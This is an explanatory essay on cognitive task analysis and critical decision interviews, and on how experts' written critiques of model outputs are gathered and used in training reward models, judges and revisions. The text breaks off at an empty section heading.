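# Cognitive task analysis interviews as a way to get richer critiques from experts

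## What do experts leave out when they explain a judgment?

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, think and decide while they do skilled work. Most are interviews, and some add observation. The methods developed largely in the 1980s, when engineers wanted specialists' knowledge for expert systems (programs that reasoned from if-then rules) and a few American psychologists wanted to know how fire commanders make decisions. Both groups found that people who were clearly good at their work gave few details about how they did it.

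Developers of large language models now face a similar problem. They pay physicians, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to judge what the models write, and train the models on those judgments. The form of a judgment strongly affects how much of the specialist's thinking it records.

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman tells a model that her jaw aches when she climbs stairs and stops aching when she rests. Reply A suggests a painkiller, soft food and a visit to the dentist. Reply B tells her to see a doctor promptly because the pain may come from her heart. A physician has to judge the two replies.

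The physician might simply pick B. This is a preference vote, in which an expert chooses the better of two or more outputs without giving a reason. Zou and Xu (2026) object in *BC Protocol* that such rankings don't explain why one answer is better than the other. The objection is fair here, since the vote doesn't show whether the physician chose B for its medical content, its tone or its length.

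Or the physician might score reply A against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Suppose the criteria are "recommends seeing a professional", "gives no unsafe dose" and "uses plain language". Reply A gets full marks. A better rubric would include a criterion about the heart, but someone has to think of it before scoring starts.

A critique is an expert's statement, written or spoken, of what is good or wrong in a piece of work and why. A critique of reply A could be: "This treats the pain as a tooth problem. Pain that comes with effort and goes away with rest suggests the heart, and there is no question here about chest tightness or breathlessness." The link between pain and effort is a cue, a detail that an expert uses, knowingly or not, to recognise the kind of case. The missing question is an anomaly, which is something the expert did not expect to find or, as here, something the expert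 expected but did not find.

A busier physician would write only "misses possible cardiac cause". That is correct and enough for a colleague, but it leaves out the cue and the anomaly. It is an unprompted critique, the kind an expert gives in answer to a general request such as "explain your choice". A probed critique answers specific questions about what the expert noticed, expected and ruled out. Probing only makes sense if experts can say more than they volunteer, and there are several reasons to think they can.

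### Knowing more than one can tell

The standard account comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which starts from skills like cycling. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. Similarly, people can recognise a familiar face in a crowd at a glance, but any description they can give of it would fit many other people. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and Polanyi notes that even then the picture was only one clue among others. He says the same of medical diagnosis, where the textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

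Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A person recognizes a whole, such as a face or a disease, by relying on particulars without attending to them. If she turns her attention to the particulars, they stop working as clues and start to look different. Similarly, if someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, the word loses its meaning. Polanyi later summarized the idea in the sentence people usually quote, "we can know more than we can tell". What a person knows but cannot readily put into words is usually called tacit knowledge, and it shows in what the person does.

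"Readily" matters in that definition because Polanyi did not hold that the particulars are always out of reach. In some experiments he cites, people came to anticipate an electric shock when they saw certain nonsense syllables, yet named the wrong syllables when the experimenters asked. The syllables were in plain view, and a person who learned which ones mattered could see them. In another experiment, people learned to switch off an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so no interviewer could get them to describe it. Polanyi treats both as tacit knowing, which is one reason later writers can cite him on opposite sides.

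### What practice does to an explanation

People seem to leave out more of their reasoning as they gain practice. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) gives the usual explanation, drawn from earlier studies in which people talked while they worked. A novice works through a task one deliberate step at a time, and the steps leave a trace in memory that she can report. Some of an expert's steps have become automatic and leave much less of a trace. So an expert who cannot say how she reached an answer may be willing to explain but remember little of what she did.

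The studies behind the phrase "expert blind spot" measured teachers' beliefs about what pupils find difficult, though people often use the phrase for what experts leave out of their explanations. Nathan and colleagues compared how well ninth-grade pupils solved algebra problems with how hard teachers thought the problems were. The pupils solved fewer than 30% of problems set as equations and more than 50% of those set in words. Thirty-nine high school teachers expected the reverse, and their ranking of the problems was unrelated to the pupils' results (a rank correlation of zero). Thirty middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, got close to the true order, with a correlation of 0.73. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) also found that, among 48 trainee teachers, those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils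 must master equations before they can handle word problems.

Nathan and Petrosino found that experts can misjudge what outsiders find hard. Zou and Xu cite the study for the claim that experts are no longer conscious of their small reasoning steps, but it did not measure skipped steps. The finding still bears on critiques, because an expert who is wrong about what outsiders find hard will probably also be wrong about what she needs to spell out for them.

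Experts also leave things out from habit, because they write for readers who want the finding. They may remember the rejected alternatives very well and still cut them for looking untidy. Zou and Xu report that their expert produced finished conclusions in dense terminology when writing alone, but left in the hesitations and abandoned ideas in conversation. The evidence is slight (one expert, in fiction writing, who is also one of the two authors), but anyone who has read a referee's report will recognise the description.

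### How experts recognise a situation

If the steps are automatic, an interviewer needs some theory of what to ask about. Most CTA interviews take theirs from Gary Klein, an American research psychologist who began studying fire commanders in the 1980s. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) retells his first interview. The fire chief said it would be short, because "I don't make decisions." He said he just followed protocol. Klein asked to see the protocol, but nobody had written it down. To address this, Klein's team redefined a decision as any moment when a novice could have acted differently from the expert.

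Klein built the recognition-primed decision model from such interviews. The model is easiest to follow using the real fire he works through in his chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993).

A commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building. He sees no smoke or flames from the front. Round the side, through a basement window, he sees that the laundry chute is alight. He has a type for this, a fire in a vertical shaft, and since there is no smoke outside he takes it to be just starting. In Klein's account, recognising the type brings four things with it:

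- cues worth watching (how far up the shaft has the fire got?)
- expectancies about what will happen next (the crews can get above it in time)
- goals that are realistic (put it out before it gets out of control)
- a typical action (send teams with hoses to the first and second floors)

If he has time, the commander imagines carrying out this action to see whether anything will go wrong, which Klein calls mental simulation. He acts on the plan if it holds up, adjusts it if it nearly works, and moves to the next most typical action if it fails. He takes the first plan that will work, without comparing options to find the best one. He usually doesn't recall a particular earlier fire either. Klein's team expected commanders to rely on remembered cases and probed for them, but the commanders could rarely name one because years of fires had merged into a general sense of what is typical.

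Then the crews report that the fire has already passed the second floor. Back at the front, the commander sees smoke coming from under the eaves. This contradicts what he expected, so he drops his reading of the situation. He now judges that the whole building is burning, not just the shaft, and his goals and the cues he attends to change with that judgment. He turns to search and rescue, a second alarm and the front stairway. The side stairway, which was the centre of operations a few minutes earlier, is no longer important.

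The model accounts for anomalies through expectancies. The flow chart in Klein (2008), *Naturalistic Decision Making*, has a box labelled "Are expectancies violated?", and if the answer is yes, the decision maker reassesses the situation. An absent sign can also violate an expectancy. The commander could learn something from the missing smoke only because he knew how much smoke an older fire would make. Van Gelder (2016), in *Missing Pieces*, summarises Klein's later advice on noticing what did not happen, though he found it disappointing. In that summary, experience sets up expectations, often unconscious ones, and when something violates them the person may feel only unease about what is missing. Absent signs seem to be a serious problem for critiques of text, because the critic has no words on the page to underline. The worst fault in reply A, for example, was a question that nobody asked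 the patient.

Interviewers can also use the model to choose their questions. They can ask what the expert saw, what the expert expected to happen next and whether it did, what the expert was trying to achieve, and what someone with less experience would have done in the same situation.

The share of expert judgment that relies on recognition is less settled than summaries suggest. ShadowBox Training counts 117 recognition-based decisions out of 134, or 87%, and Klein's 2008 article gives 80% to 90% for fire commanders. The figures Klein tabulated in 1993 are generally lower. Recognition accounted for 80% of 156 decision points among city fire commanders, but that study included trivial decisions. When the researchers looked only at non-routine command decisions, the share fell to 58% for experienced commanders and 46% for novices. For tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training,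 it was 42%. Recognition therefore accounts for about half of difficult decisions. The most relevant figure for people who judge text may be the 60% for design engineers, who were under no time pressure, but none of the five studies looked at people grading written work.

Most of this evidence also comes from what people told interviewers. Klein concedes that the commanders might have been comparing options unconsciously or giving unreliable reports, but replies that the burden of proof is on whoever thinks so. The chess studies are more reassuring because the researchers could check the moves, and the first ones players thought of were much better than chance.

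### Too obvious, unasked, unsayable

Omissions from a critique have at least three different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Experts leave out some of what they know because they think it is too obvious to say. Every physician knows that pain during exertion suggests a heart problem, so a physician writing for other physicians doesn't mention it. Almost any question from an outsider will prompt the physician to explain it.

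Experts mention other things only when asked the right question. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not say how. When the researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, took them through specific incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein follow Herbert Simon in treating such intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", which implies that there are cues to find even when the person cannot list them. If intuition is recognition, though, the cues are only worth finding where the work is regular enough to teach them and the expert has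 had the chance to learn them, and an expert with experience of patients may not have had that chance with text about patients.

Experts also leave out some things because they cannot put them into words. Interviews can draw out what experts omit because it seems too obvious or because nobody has asked, although Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to assume that the answers are true. Interviews cannot draw out what experts are unable to say, and people disagree about how much of expertise that is. Gourlay, in *On some cracks in the "engine" of knowledge-creation*, argues that tacit knowledge can never be specified in words. On this view, the nurses' list of cues represents their knowledge and should not be mistaken for the knowledge itself. Researchers in Klein's tradition are more hopeful, and could point to the instructional programme for new nurses that came out of the work with those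 nurses.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two guides to answering pupils' mistakes. Earlier researchers had drawn the first, a three-step guide, from CTA interviews with four expert mathematics tutors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the second from 320 tutoring exchanges that included experts' actual replies. Novice tutors who trained with the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores, on a ten-point scale, than novices who trained with the interview guide.

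The tutors' conduct contained something that the interviews had failed to pass on, but it could probably have been put into words. The gain was almost all in how caring the replies were, with no significant difference in usefulness. The experts had mentioned encouraging and motivating the pupil, but the interview guide included these only as two options in its lists of ten strategies and ten intentions behind them. The model's guide made acknowledgement and encouragement separate steps. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps as well, its advantage over the interview guide was no longer significant. The fault seems to lie more in how the interviews were written up than in any limit on what words can convey.

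Three methods are meant to recover some of what experts leave out. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* reports that he and two colleagues developed the method of that name in 1988. In it, an interviewer takes an expert through one real, difficult incident several times, asking set questions about cues, goals and options. A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while doing a task or just after it. Cue-based probes are prepared questions, each aimed at one kind of knowledge, such as "what would a novice have missed here?" None of these methods was designed for a specialist with a queue of model outputs to review. Would using one of them reveal more of what decided the specialist's verdict than an empty box labelled "explain your choice", and would the difference be worth the extra time?

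## What do paid experts write when nobody questions them, and how is it used?

Annotators usually vote before they reach the empty comment box. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version from the chip company Nvidia. An annotator sees a user's request and two model outputs. She scores each output on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then she chooses one of seven options: three for each output, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better", and one for when neither output is valid. She can't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted her to look for small differences. Finally, she explains her choice in writing. Three to five people do each task independently. Their votes agree only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers drop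 the outlying votes.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for longer comments in Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3*. More than 7,000 annotators were told to write 50 to 250 words on each output they reviewed, beginning with a set phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful". Annotators on science and programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. The comments averaged 438 characters, or about 70 words. Those on code were the longest, probably because checking code turns up concrete faults to write about.

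Experts can write very good critiques without being prompted, identifying what an answer leaves out and explaining why that matters. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a system's answers about papers the scientists had written. One question was how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into use. The scientist wrote that the answer was accurate but left out the main test, and that this mattered because most of the lessons about improving the array came from it. A developer who assessed the same answer noticed that information was missing, but not that the answer had the order of the tests wrong.

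Ten more scientists then assessed answers about their own papers. Unaided, they caught errors of correctness and completeness. With a list of 20 error types, they also seemed to catch subtle fabrications and bad citations that they had passed over. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that experts can see more in a text than they report unaided.

### Revising outputs and training critics

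Suppose a developer has the physician's critique of reply A, which treated jaw pain on the stairs as a tooth problem. The most direct way to use the critique is to show a model the patient's message, reply A and the critique, and ask for a better reply. The developer then trains the model to give that better reply to the patient's message alone. The training data doesn't include the critique, so any point in it that the better reply doesn't reflect is lost.

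Alternatively, the developer can train a critic, a model that learns from many human critiques to write new ones. *HelpSteer3* uses three models in a row, in which the first answers, the second comments on the answer, and the third edits it. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, separates methods like this, which use text while a model is answering, from methods that use text to change the model itself. The line is not sharp. Wang and colleagues also trained models on the edited answers, and the model that had written the first drafts rose from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests on which another model judges the answers. (The system also wrote several drafts and kept the best, so the comments don't deserve all the credit.)

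To test whether the comments mattered, the researchers trained a second editor on the same human edits without the comments. On Arena Hard, the editor trained with comments scored 86.4. The one trained without them scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers at 85.0. The margins of error are about ±1.5 points, so the difference between the editors is uncertain. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor trained without comments scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that only hard questions need targeted feedback.

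They also found that many of the critic's comments described an answer's quality without suggesting any change. Only about one comment in four was usable. To find the usable ones, they ranked the comments by how many words like "however" and "lack" each contained. Increasing the number of usable comments from two to sixteen raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. The critic had learned to comment by imitating people whose instructions asked how helpful the answer was overall, which they could answer fully without proposing a fix.

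### Turning critiques into criteria

A third use of experts' comments is to derive a rubric from them. Asking experts for criteria directly can work badly. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts struggled to design evaluation criteria, partly because they knew little about AI, and they tired of repetitive tasks. Extracting the criteria from comments they have already written avoids at least the first problem.

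In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each *HelpSteer3* comment into yes-or-no criteria, such as "code readability: no", and to cite the words that supported each one. They then trained a reward model, a model whose scores are used to train another model, to predict whether an output meets a given criterion. It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model picks the better answer. A second reward model, trained on votes about the same requests and outputs, scored 78.5 and 68.9.

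Some of that lead comes from the researchers giving the criteria model the most suitable criterion for each kind of question during the test, which a model trained on votes can't use. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the criteria model scored 81.9 and 70.9, and its lead over the vote-trained model fell from 5.1 and 7.4 points to 3.4 and 2.0.

The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, with each kind of reward. Its score on a harder version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with criteria and to 47.5 with votes. This comparison is less controlled, because only the criteria-based reward model reasoned before scoring in this experiment.

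The comments yielded 1.2 million criteria, and Wang and colleagues kept about 100,000. They kept a criterion only if the other annotators of the same output had made a similar point. If only one physician in three noticed the link between jaw pain and effort, this filter would delete the observation. A looser filter gave slightly worse reward models, so on these tests the less widely shared remarks seem mostly to have added noise. Of the 1,414 distinct criteria that remained, 55% were single words, and the most common words were "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance", which people without specialist knowledge could also have suggested.

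### Critiques in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. A score says how good the output was but not where it went wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add a critique in the middle. The model answers, a critic comments, and the model answers again with the comment in view. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a response to the original request, when no comment is available. The size of the push depends on

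score of this second answer − average score of the first answers.

The usual method would compare second answers with one another. This comparison fails when critiques work well, because if every second answer is right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues also tried a variant that trains the model to predict the critique.

Both variants beat training on scores alone. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the model reached 37% with scores, 80% when it learned from its second answers and 88% when it learned to predict critiques. The gains in competition mathematics were much smaller (53%, 55% and 57%, in the same order). In story writing, graded by a model, the marks rose from 6.8 out of 10 with scores to 8.8 and 8.4. When the researchers replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict on whether the answer was correct, learning from second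 answers worked clearly less well, so the content of the critique mattered and not just the chance to try again. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise combined critiques with scores and beat scores alone across eight reasoning tasks.

The critic in Song and colleagues' experiments, however, was a language model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so the learner may simply have been picking up a stronger model's reasoning. An expert's critique could help in the same way, but only if it contains something the learner lacks.

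The best evidence on critiques written by people comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba. The team was training judges, which are models that compare two outputs, write a critique and then vote. Developers usually reward a judge for the right vote, but there are only two possible votes, so a judge can be right for a bad reason. The team found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct votes and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique.

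Their remedy uses the human comments from *HelpSteer3*. A language model picks out the main points of the human's and the judge's critiques and measures the overlap. A wrong vote gets a reward of 0, and a right vote gets 1 plus a bonus if the overlap is large enough. Many training examples had no human critique, so another model was trained to predict the bonus for those.

For a small judge, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Wang and colleagues print 64.8%, but that is not the average of the seven scores they list.) The effect looked larger when the researchers used the judge to train another language model. Four other models compared that model's answers with those of a model trained by a judge that had learned from votes alone. On average, they preferred the first model's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest ties. In its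 critiques, the judge trained on human comments used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the judge trained on votes alone favoured "comprehensive" and "clear".

*HelpSteer2-Preference* had reported the opposite in 2024. A judge trained to write out the annotators' reasons and then vote scored 88.1 on RewardBench, another test of picking the better answer, while one trained on the votes alone scored 90.0. The researchers suspected that a model can infer why one output is better, and that this is more effective than copying people's explanations. However, they had only about 6,600 examples, and noted that the annotators had written in free form and that more structured guidance might lead to a different conclusion.

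The two results may be compatible. The 2024 judge had to reproduce the annotators' wording, so it focused mostly on phrasing. The 2026 judge received a bonus for making the same main points in any words. If this difference explains the results, human critiques contain information that votes lack, but it is a small part of the text.

### What 411 finance professionals wrote

These experiments provide little evidence of what specialists write when no minimum length applies. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) has the most detailed record. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, who work at Microsoft, call their method SME-C, for "Subject Matter Expert Critique". It is meant to produce reference answers and rubrics for testing models, without paying experts to write the answers.

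They studied business briefs, which are written analyses of a company's performance or prospects. They put 520 questions about listed companies to three web-connected chatbots. Participants saw each question with the three answers side by side and chose the best for content, for format and overall. Participants then answered two open questions, about what they liked in the preferred answer and what would make it even better. A pilot with 107 people covered 101 of the questions, and a larger round with 304 people covered the other 419. The larger round had separate open questions about content, format and overall quality. The two rounds produced 3,853 critiques, at $15 for a set of ten.

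The comments were short. Those on strengths averaged 15 words and those on improvements 12. Of the improvement comments, 9.5% were blank and another 23% had one to five words. The most common praise in the pilot was for depth of information (38% of evaluations), followed by clarity and brevity (30%). The requests were mostly about layout:

| Requested improvement | Share of pilot evaluations |
|---|---|
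| Better section headings | 20% |
| Summaries or tables | 18% |
| Sources | 13% |
| Less length | 6% |

A careful reader with no background in finance could have made any of these requests.

One reason may be time. In the pilot, the three answers to a question totaled about 1,480 words on average, and participants spent 20 to 30 minutes on ten questions. At two or three minutes per question, reading everything would require at least 500 words a minute, about twice a normal reading speed, even with no time spent voting or typing. Most participants must have skimmed, and skimming readers notice headings and tables. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that showing answers side by side may draw attention to visual features and discourage close reading.

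Some comments showed more. One question was about the average profit margin of T-Mobile US over five years, and all nine participants preferred the answer with a table. Their suggestions included putting the latest year first and adding figures for 2025. But one participant also explained that another answer "uses approximation and would be considered less reliable". The approximate figures were a cue, in the sense used earlier, but the participant didn't explain what the figures made them suspect.

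Ling and colleagues then tested how useful the critiques were. A language model revised every answer from the larger round in two ways. For the critique-based version, it received a digest of the experts' comments and was told to keep what they had praised and make the changes they had asked for. For the vote-based version, it was told which answer the experts had preferred but received none of their comments, and had to make improvements using "external knowledge and domain best practices".

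A hundred new professionals compared the versions without knowing which was which. The comparison covered the 50 questions on which the first group had agreed most strongly about the best answer. For each question, the professionals rated that answer and its two revisions, producing 500 sets of ratings in total.

| Version | Mean rating (1–10) | Questions on which it rated highest | Those choosing it as best who wanted no further changes |
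|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 | 42% |
| Revised from critiques | 7.33 | 22 | 52% |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 | 41% |

Both revisions were reliably better than the original, but they did not reliably differ from each other (p = 0.70). The study was large enough that an average advantage for critiques of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely, based on a calculation from the p-value that treats the ratings as independent.

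The count by question looks better for critiques, which won 22 to 10, and is the strongest sign in the study that the comments contributed something. But each question had only about ten raters, who often disagreed, so the average for one question could easily be off by half a point. Raters were essentially split on more than half of the 50 questions. The difference in the last column could also be due to chance (p = 0.55).

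Revision helped weak answers most, by up to four points, while answers that started at 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Part of this pattern is statistical, since an answer rated unusually high by luck will tend to look worse in any comparison. Ling and colleagues also found that restructuring did real damage by diluting answers that were already specific. The vote-based version was better at cutting. In one case it reduced a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based version kept much of the irrelevant material, as expected given its instructions to preserve what the experts had liked.

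### Why critiques and votes came out level

One interpretation is that critiques add little to votes, because a comment asking for headings, a table and sources gives a capable language model no new information about what a business brief should contain. Another is that this is true only of critiques like these. The participants wrote a dozen words quickly, and Ling and colleagues call them "semi-expert" because the study recruited people who regularly read or write business briefs, without requiring deep training in accounting or valuation.

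The study can't separate the two, since every participant answered the same kind of open question and nobody asked a follow-up. Its comparison of critiques with votes is also indirect. The vote-based version started from the winning answer but otherwise made little use of the votes, and most of its improvements came from what the model already knew about finance. The study had no version in which a model revised an answer without expert input. The model that processed the critiques also added expectations that participants had not stated, such as comparisons with competitors. The study therefore partly compared a model's ideas with a mixture of the same model's ideas and a few words from each expert.

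The choice of questions probably mattered too. When eight or more people pick the same answer, its merits are likely to be obvious enough for a model to find without written reasons. Those reasons should be most useful where experts disagree, but the test left those questions out.

The first reading is hard to defend as a general claim. The *HelpSteer3* comments were also unprompted, but they were about five times as long, and two teams got better judges or reward models from them than from votes alone. Ling and colleagues themselves partly blame the questions, writing that questions that drew out only general critiques gave "correspondingly coarse evaluation signals".

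Still, that doesn't establish the second reading. Training a small judge differs from advising a strong model on how to revise a brief, and the strong model has less to learn. Longer comments might just be the same requests for headings and tables in more words. Whether they add anything depends on how much the participants noticed but didn't write down. A finance professional who asked only for a table may have seen nothing else wrong, or may have doubted one of the figures and moved on to the next question.

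## How does a critical decision interview work?

In a critical decision method (CDM) interview, the interviewer and the expert go back over one difficult case several times. The method grew out of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. In Flanagan's technique, people describe a particular occasion at work, what they were trying to do and what they did. Studies that used it generally found that people report unusual events more fully and accurately than ordinary ones.

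Brown, Power and Gore (2024) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that researchers using Flanagan's technique want an account of behaviour, whereas interviewers using the newer CTA methods ask about the person's thinking during the incident. Suppose a physician sent home a patient in pain who turned out to have a heart condition. Flanagan's technique would establish what the physician did, and a critical decision interview would also try to establish what the physician thought was causing the pain and why it seemed safe to assume so.

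The change began in 1985, when Klein and two colleagues took a loose version of Flanagan's technique to fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes 29 interviews with 26 officers about 32 incidents. (Gary Klein dates the method to 1988, the year the US Army published this work.) Like the chief who told Klein he made no decisions, the officers rarely thought they had been choosing between options, so the interviewers had to ask what else an officer could have done. If he could think of nothing, they asked about options "that a novice might be foolish enough to consider", and sometimes they had to suggest the options themselves.

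Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, wrote up the procedure for other researchers. A year later Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, presented it as a variant of Flanagan's technique, with added probes for cues, fine distinctions and judgments of what is typical. There has never been one fixed version. Klein and MacGregor's group had already used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and data analysts, and they changed the questions to suit the time available and the sponsor. Still, a typical interview runs in this order:

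1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident.
2. The expert tells the story without interruption.
3. The interviewer builds a timeline and marks the decision points.
4. The interviewer asks prepared questions, or probes, about each decision point.
5. The interviewer asks "what if" questions and compares the expert with a novice.

The 1988 guides mix the "what if" and novice questions in with the other probes. Later users of the method often ask them in a separate pass.

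### Choosing an incident and hearing it through

Klein and MacGregor look for cases between the routine and the novel, "where expertise is stretched far enough to become visible". Much of an expert's everyday work has become automatic, so questions about it bring out little. In a completely new situation the expert is a novice too, and an interviewer learns how the person reasons but not much about what the person knows. In one fire in the study, a tank ruptured at a rural oil pumping station. The local chiefs had never seen anything like it ("Our heads were like stone," one said), and they deliberated for days before calling in consultants.

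The interviewer asks the expert for a recent case that was challenging and that someone less experienced might have handled badly. Cases where the expert made a mistake are welcome, because explaining a mistake usually requires explaining what they believed at the time.

Case 12, one of the fireground incidents, is a useful example of the interview because the researchers recorded which details came out only when they probed. An officer they call Captain F had fought a house fire two months before the interview. The published account merges his first telling with the timeline, so the division between them below is a reconstruction.

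After choosing the incident, the interviewer mostly keeps quiet while the expert tells the whole story. Klein and colleagues found that this made the interviewer seem like a listener rather than an interrogator, which made officers more cooperative. It also shows what the expert considers worth mentioning. Captain F's account would have gone roughly like this. He arrived to find fire at the front door and the upstairs windows. Bystanders told him there was a woman upstairs. He and three firefighters forced their way in at the front, found the stairs in flames and called for a hose to go up them. They reached the woman within a minute, but she died, as did two men nobody had known were there.

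This part of the interview is the most like an unprompted critique. It covers the events, the actions and some of the reasons. A listener would learn that the hose went in through the front door but would have no reason to think this was a decision.

### Building the timeline

The interviewer then goes back over the story to put the events in order, with rough durations. Officers tended to recount events out of order, and the timeline exposed gaps and contradictions. Klein and MacGregor also found it useful to let people draw a map. Going through events from more than one point in time can bring back more details, and researchers had already shown that this helps eyewitnesses in police interviews.

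The timeline adds a record of what the expert knew at each moment. Captain F got the alarm at 11 p.m. and within a minute could see a glow in the sky. On the way, he began to picture the house and how to get into it. The neighbourhood had a lot of drug dealing and arson, and residents often boarded or bolted their doors against intruders. He reached the house three minutes after the alarm, already expecting a barred door. A story that began with his arrival would have left out this expectation, and forcing the door would have looked like a reaction to what he found there.

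With the timeline in place, the interviewer marks each point at which someone could reasonably have acted differently. The fireground incidents had about five such points each. In Captain F's incident, one was when he sent the hose through the front of the house, though he hadn't seen it as a choice.

### Asking the probes

At each decision point the interviewer chooses from a list of prepared questions. The wording below is adapted from the 1988 guides and the accompanying descriptions of the probes, and the examples come from the studies by Klein's group.

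| Probe | Sample wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What information did you have at that point, and how did you get it? | The colour of the smoke shows how hot the fire is |
| Knowledge | What training or experience did you need to make this decision? | The way a roof is built determines whether a crew can go onto it |
| Analogues | Which earlier case was most like this one, and how did it differ? | A billboard once fell into the street when its supports burned |
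| Goals | What were you trying to achieve? | The fire is too advanced to put out, so the aim becomes evacuation |
| Options | What else did you consider, or could you have done? | A harness, a strap or a ladder belt for lifting someone to safety |
| Expectancies | What would have happened if you had not done that? | What a wildfire commander expected, and so why he acted |
| Missing information | What information would have helped you? | More exact enemy positions, for military command staff |
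| Likely errors | How might a less experienced officer have acted differently? | Using foam on a chemical fire before the tanks have cooled |

An interviewer doesn't ask all of these questions every time. Klein and MacGregor found questions about sights and sounds of little use when they interviewed computer staff and data analysts, so they asked about concepts and typical cases instead. According to their chart, questions about the expert's own errors can bring out four of the five kinds of knowledge they list, more than any other probe.

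The fireground guide has no separate question about expectancies, although Klein's model defines an anomaly as a violated expectancy. The interviewers asked about expectancies indirectly, through a question about what would have happened if the commander had done nothing. To learn what an AI model's reply leaves out, an interviewer would probably need to ask what the expert had expected to find in it.

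"Why did you do that?" is missing from the list on purpose. Klein and colleagues avoided simply asking why, because it encourages people to speculate about their motives. They asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment. They also began by looking for rules and deliberate comparisons of options, and turned to other explanations only when an officer couldn't supply these. They had expected officers to compare two options at a time, so the finding that most considered only one was not what they had predicted. (Whether the answers are true is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

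When the interviewers probed Captain F's decision about the hose, it emerged that he could have sent the crew round the house to break some windows and attack the fire from behind, which might have been faster. He had never considered it. He explained that going in at the front was meant to drive the fire out of the house as well as put it out. Water from the back would have pushed it further in.

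The probe brought out a reason that was missing from the story and the timeline. Any recruit could recite the rule "hit the seat of the fire." But the direction of attack also matters, and Captain F had applied that knowledge without mentioning it.

Probes can also bring out some of what experts say they can't explain. In another of the incidents, a chief at a burning chemical plant had to cool some storage tanks with water before he could use foam on the fire, since water ruins foam. He said he knew when the tanks were cool enough, but "I couldn't tell you how to judge it", and he compared it to knowing when food is done. Yet he named several cues: heat waves rising from the tanks, swelling in the metal, the sound of the water hitting the sides, and the feel of the larger tanks under his hand. Klein and colleagues don't record which question produced the list. A trainee could learn from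 it where to look and listen, but would still have to learn what a cool tank sounds like.

### Asking "what if" and comparing with a novice

The interviewer uses the probes about a decision point to learn why the expert acted as they did in that case. In the last set of questions, the interviewer changes the case, or the person handling it, to find out how widely that explanation applies. They might ask what the expert would have done if one detail had been different, or at what point in their career the expert would have made the wrong decision.

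Captain F's interviewers asked whether anyone would have sent the hose round the back. He said people who should know better did it too often because they wanted to reduce the risk to their crews. Then he said it might be right if nobody was in the house, if the house wasn't worth saving, or if an attack from inside would endanger the buildings next to it. The researchers wrote that a simple decision had suddenly become complicated.

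This questioning revealed a new cue for deciding which side to attack from: whether anyone is inside. The captain's story presumably included the woman upstairs from the beginning, but only as someone to rescue. A trainee who had heard just the story could have wrongly concluded that hoses always go in at the front.

The comparison with a novice also lets the expert state the obvious. Captain F had no reason to explain to another firefighter why he went in at the front. When he had to explain why someone else would be wrong not to go in there, he gave the principle, the usual mistake, the reason people make it and the exceptions.

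### What the interviewers produce

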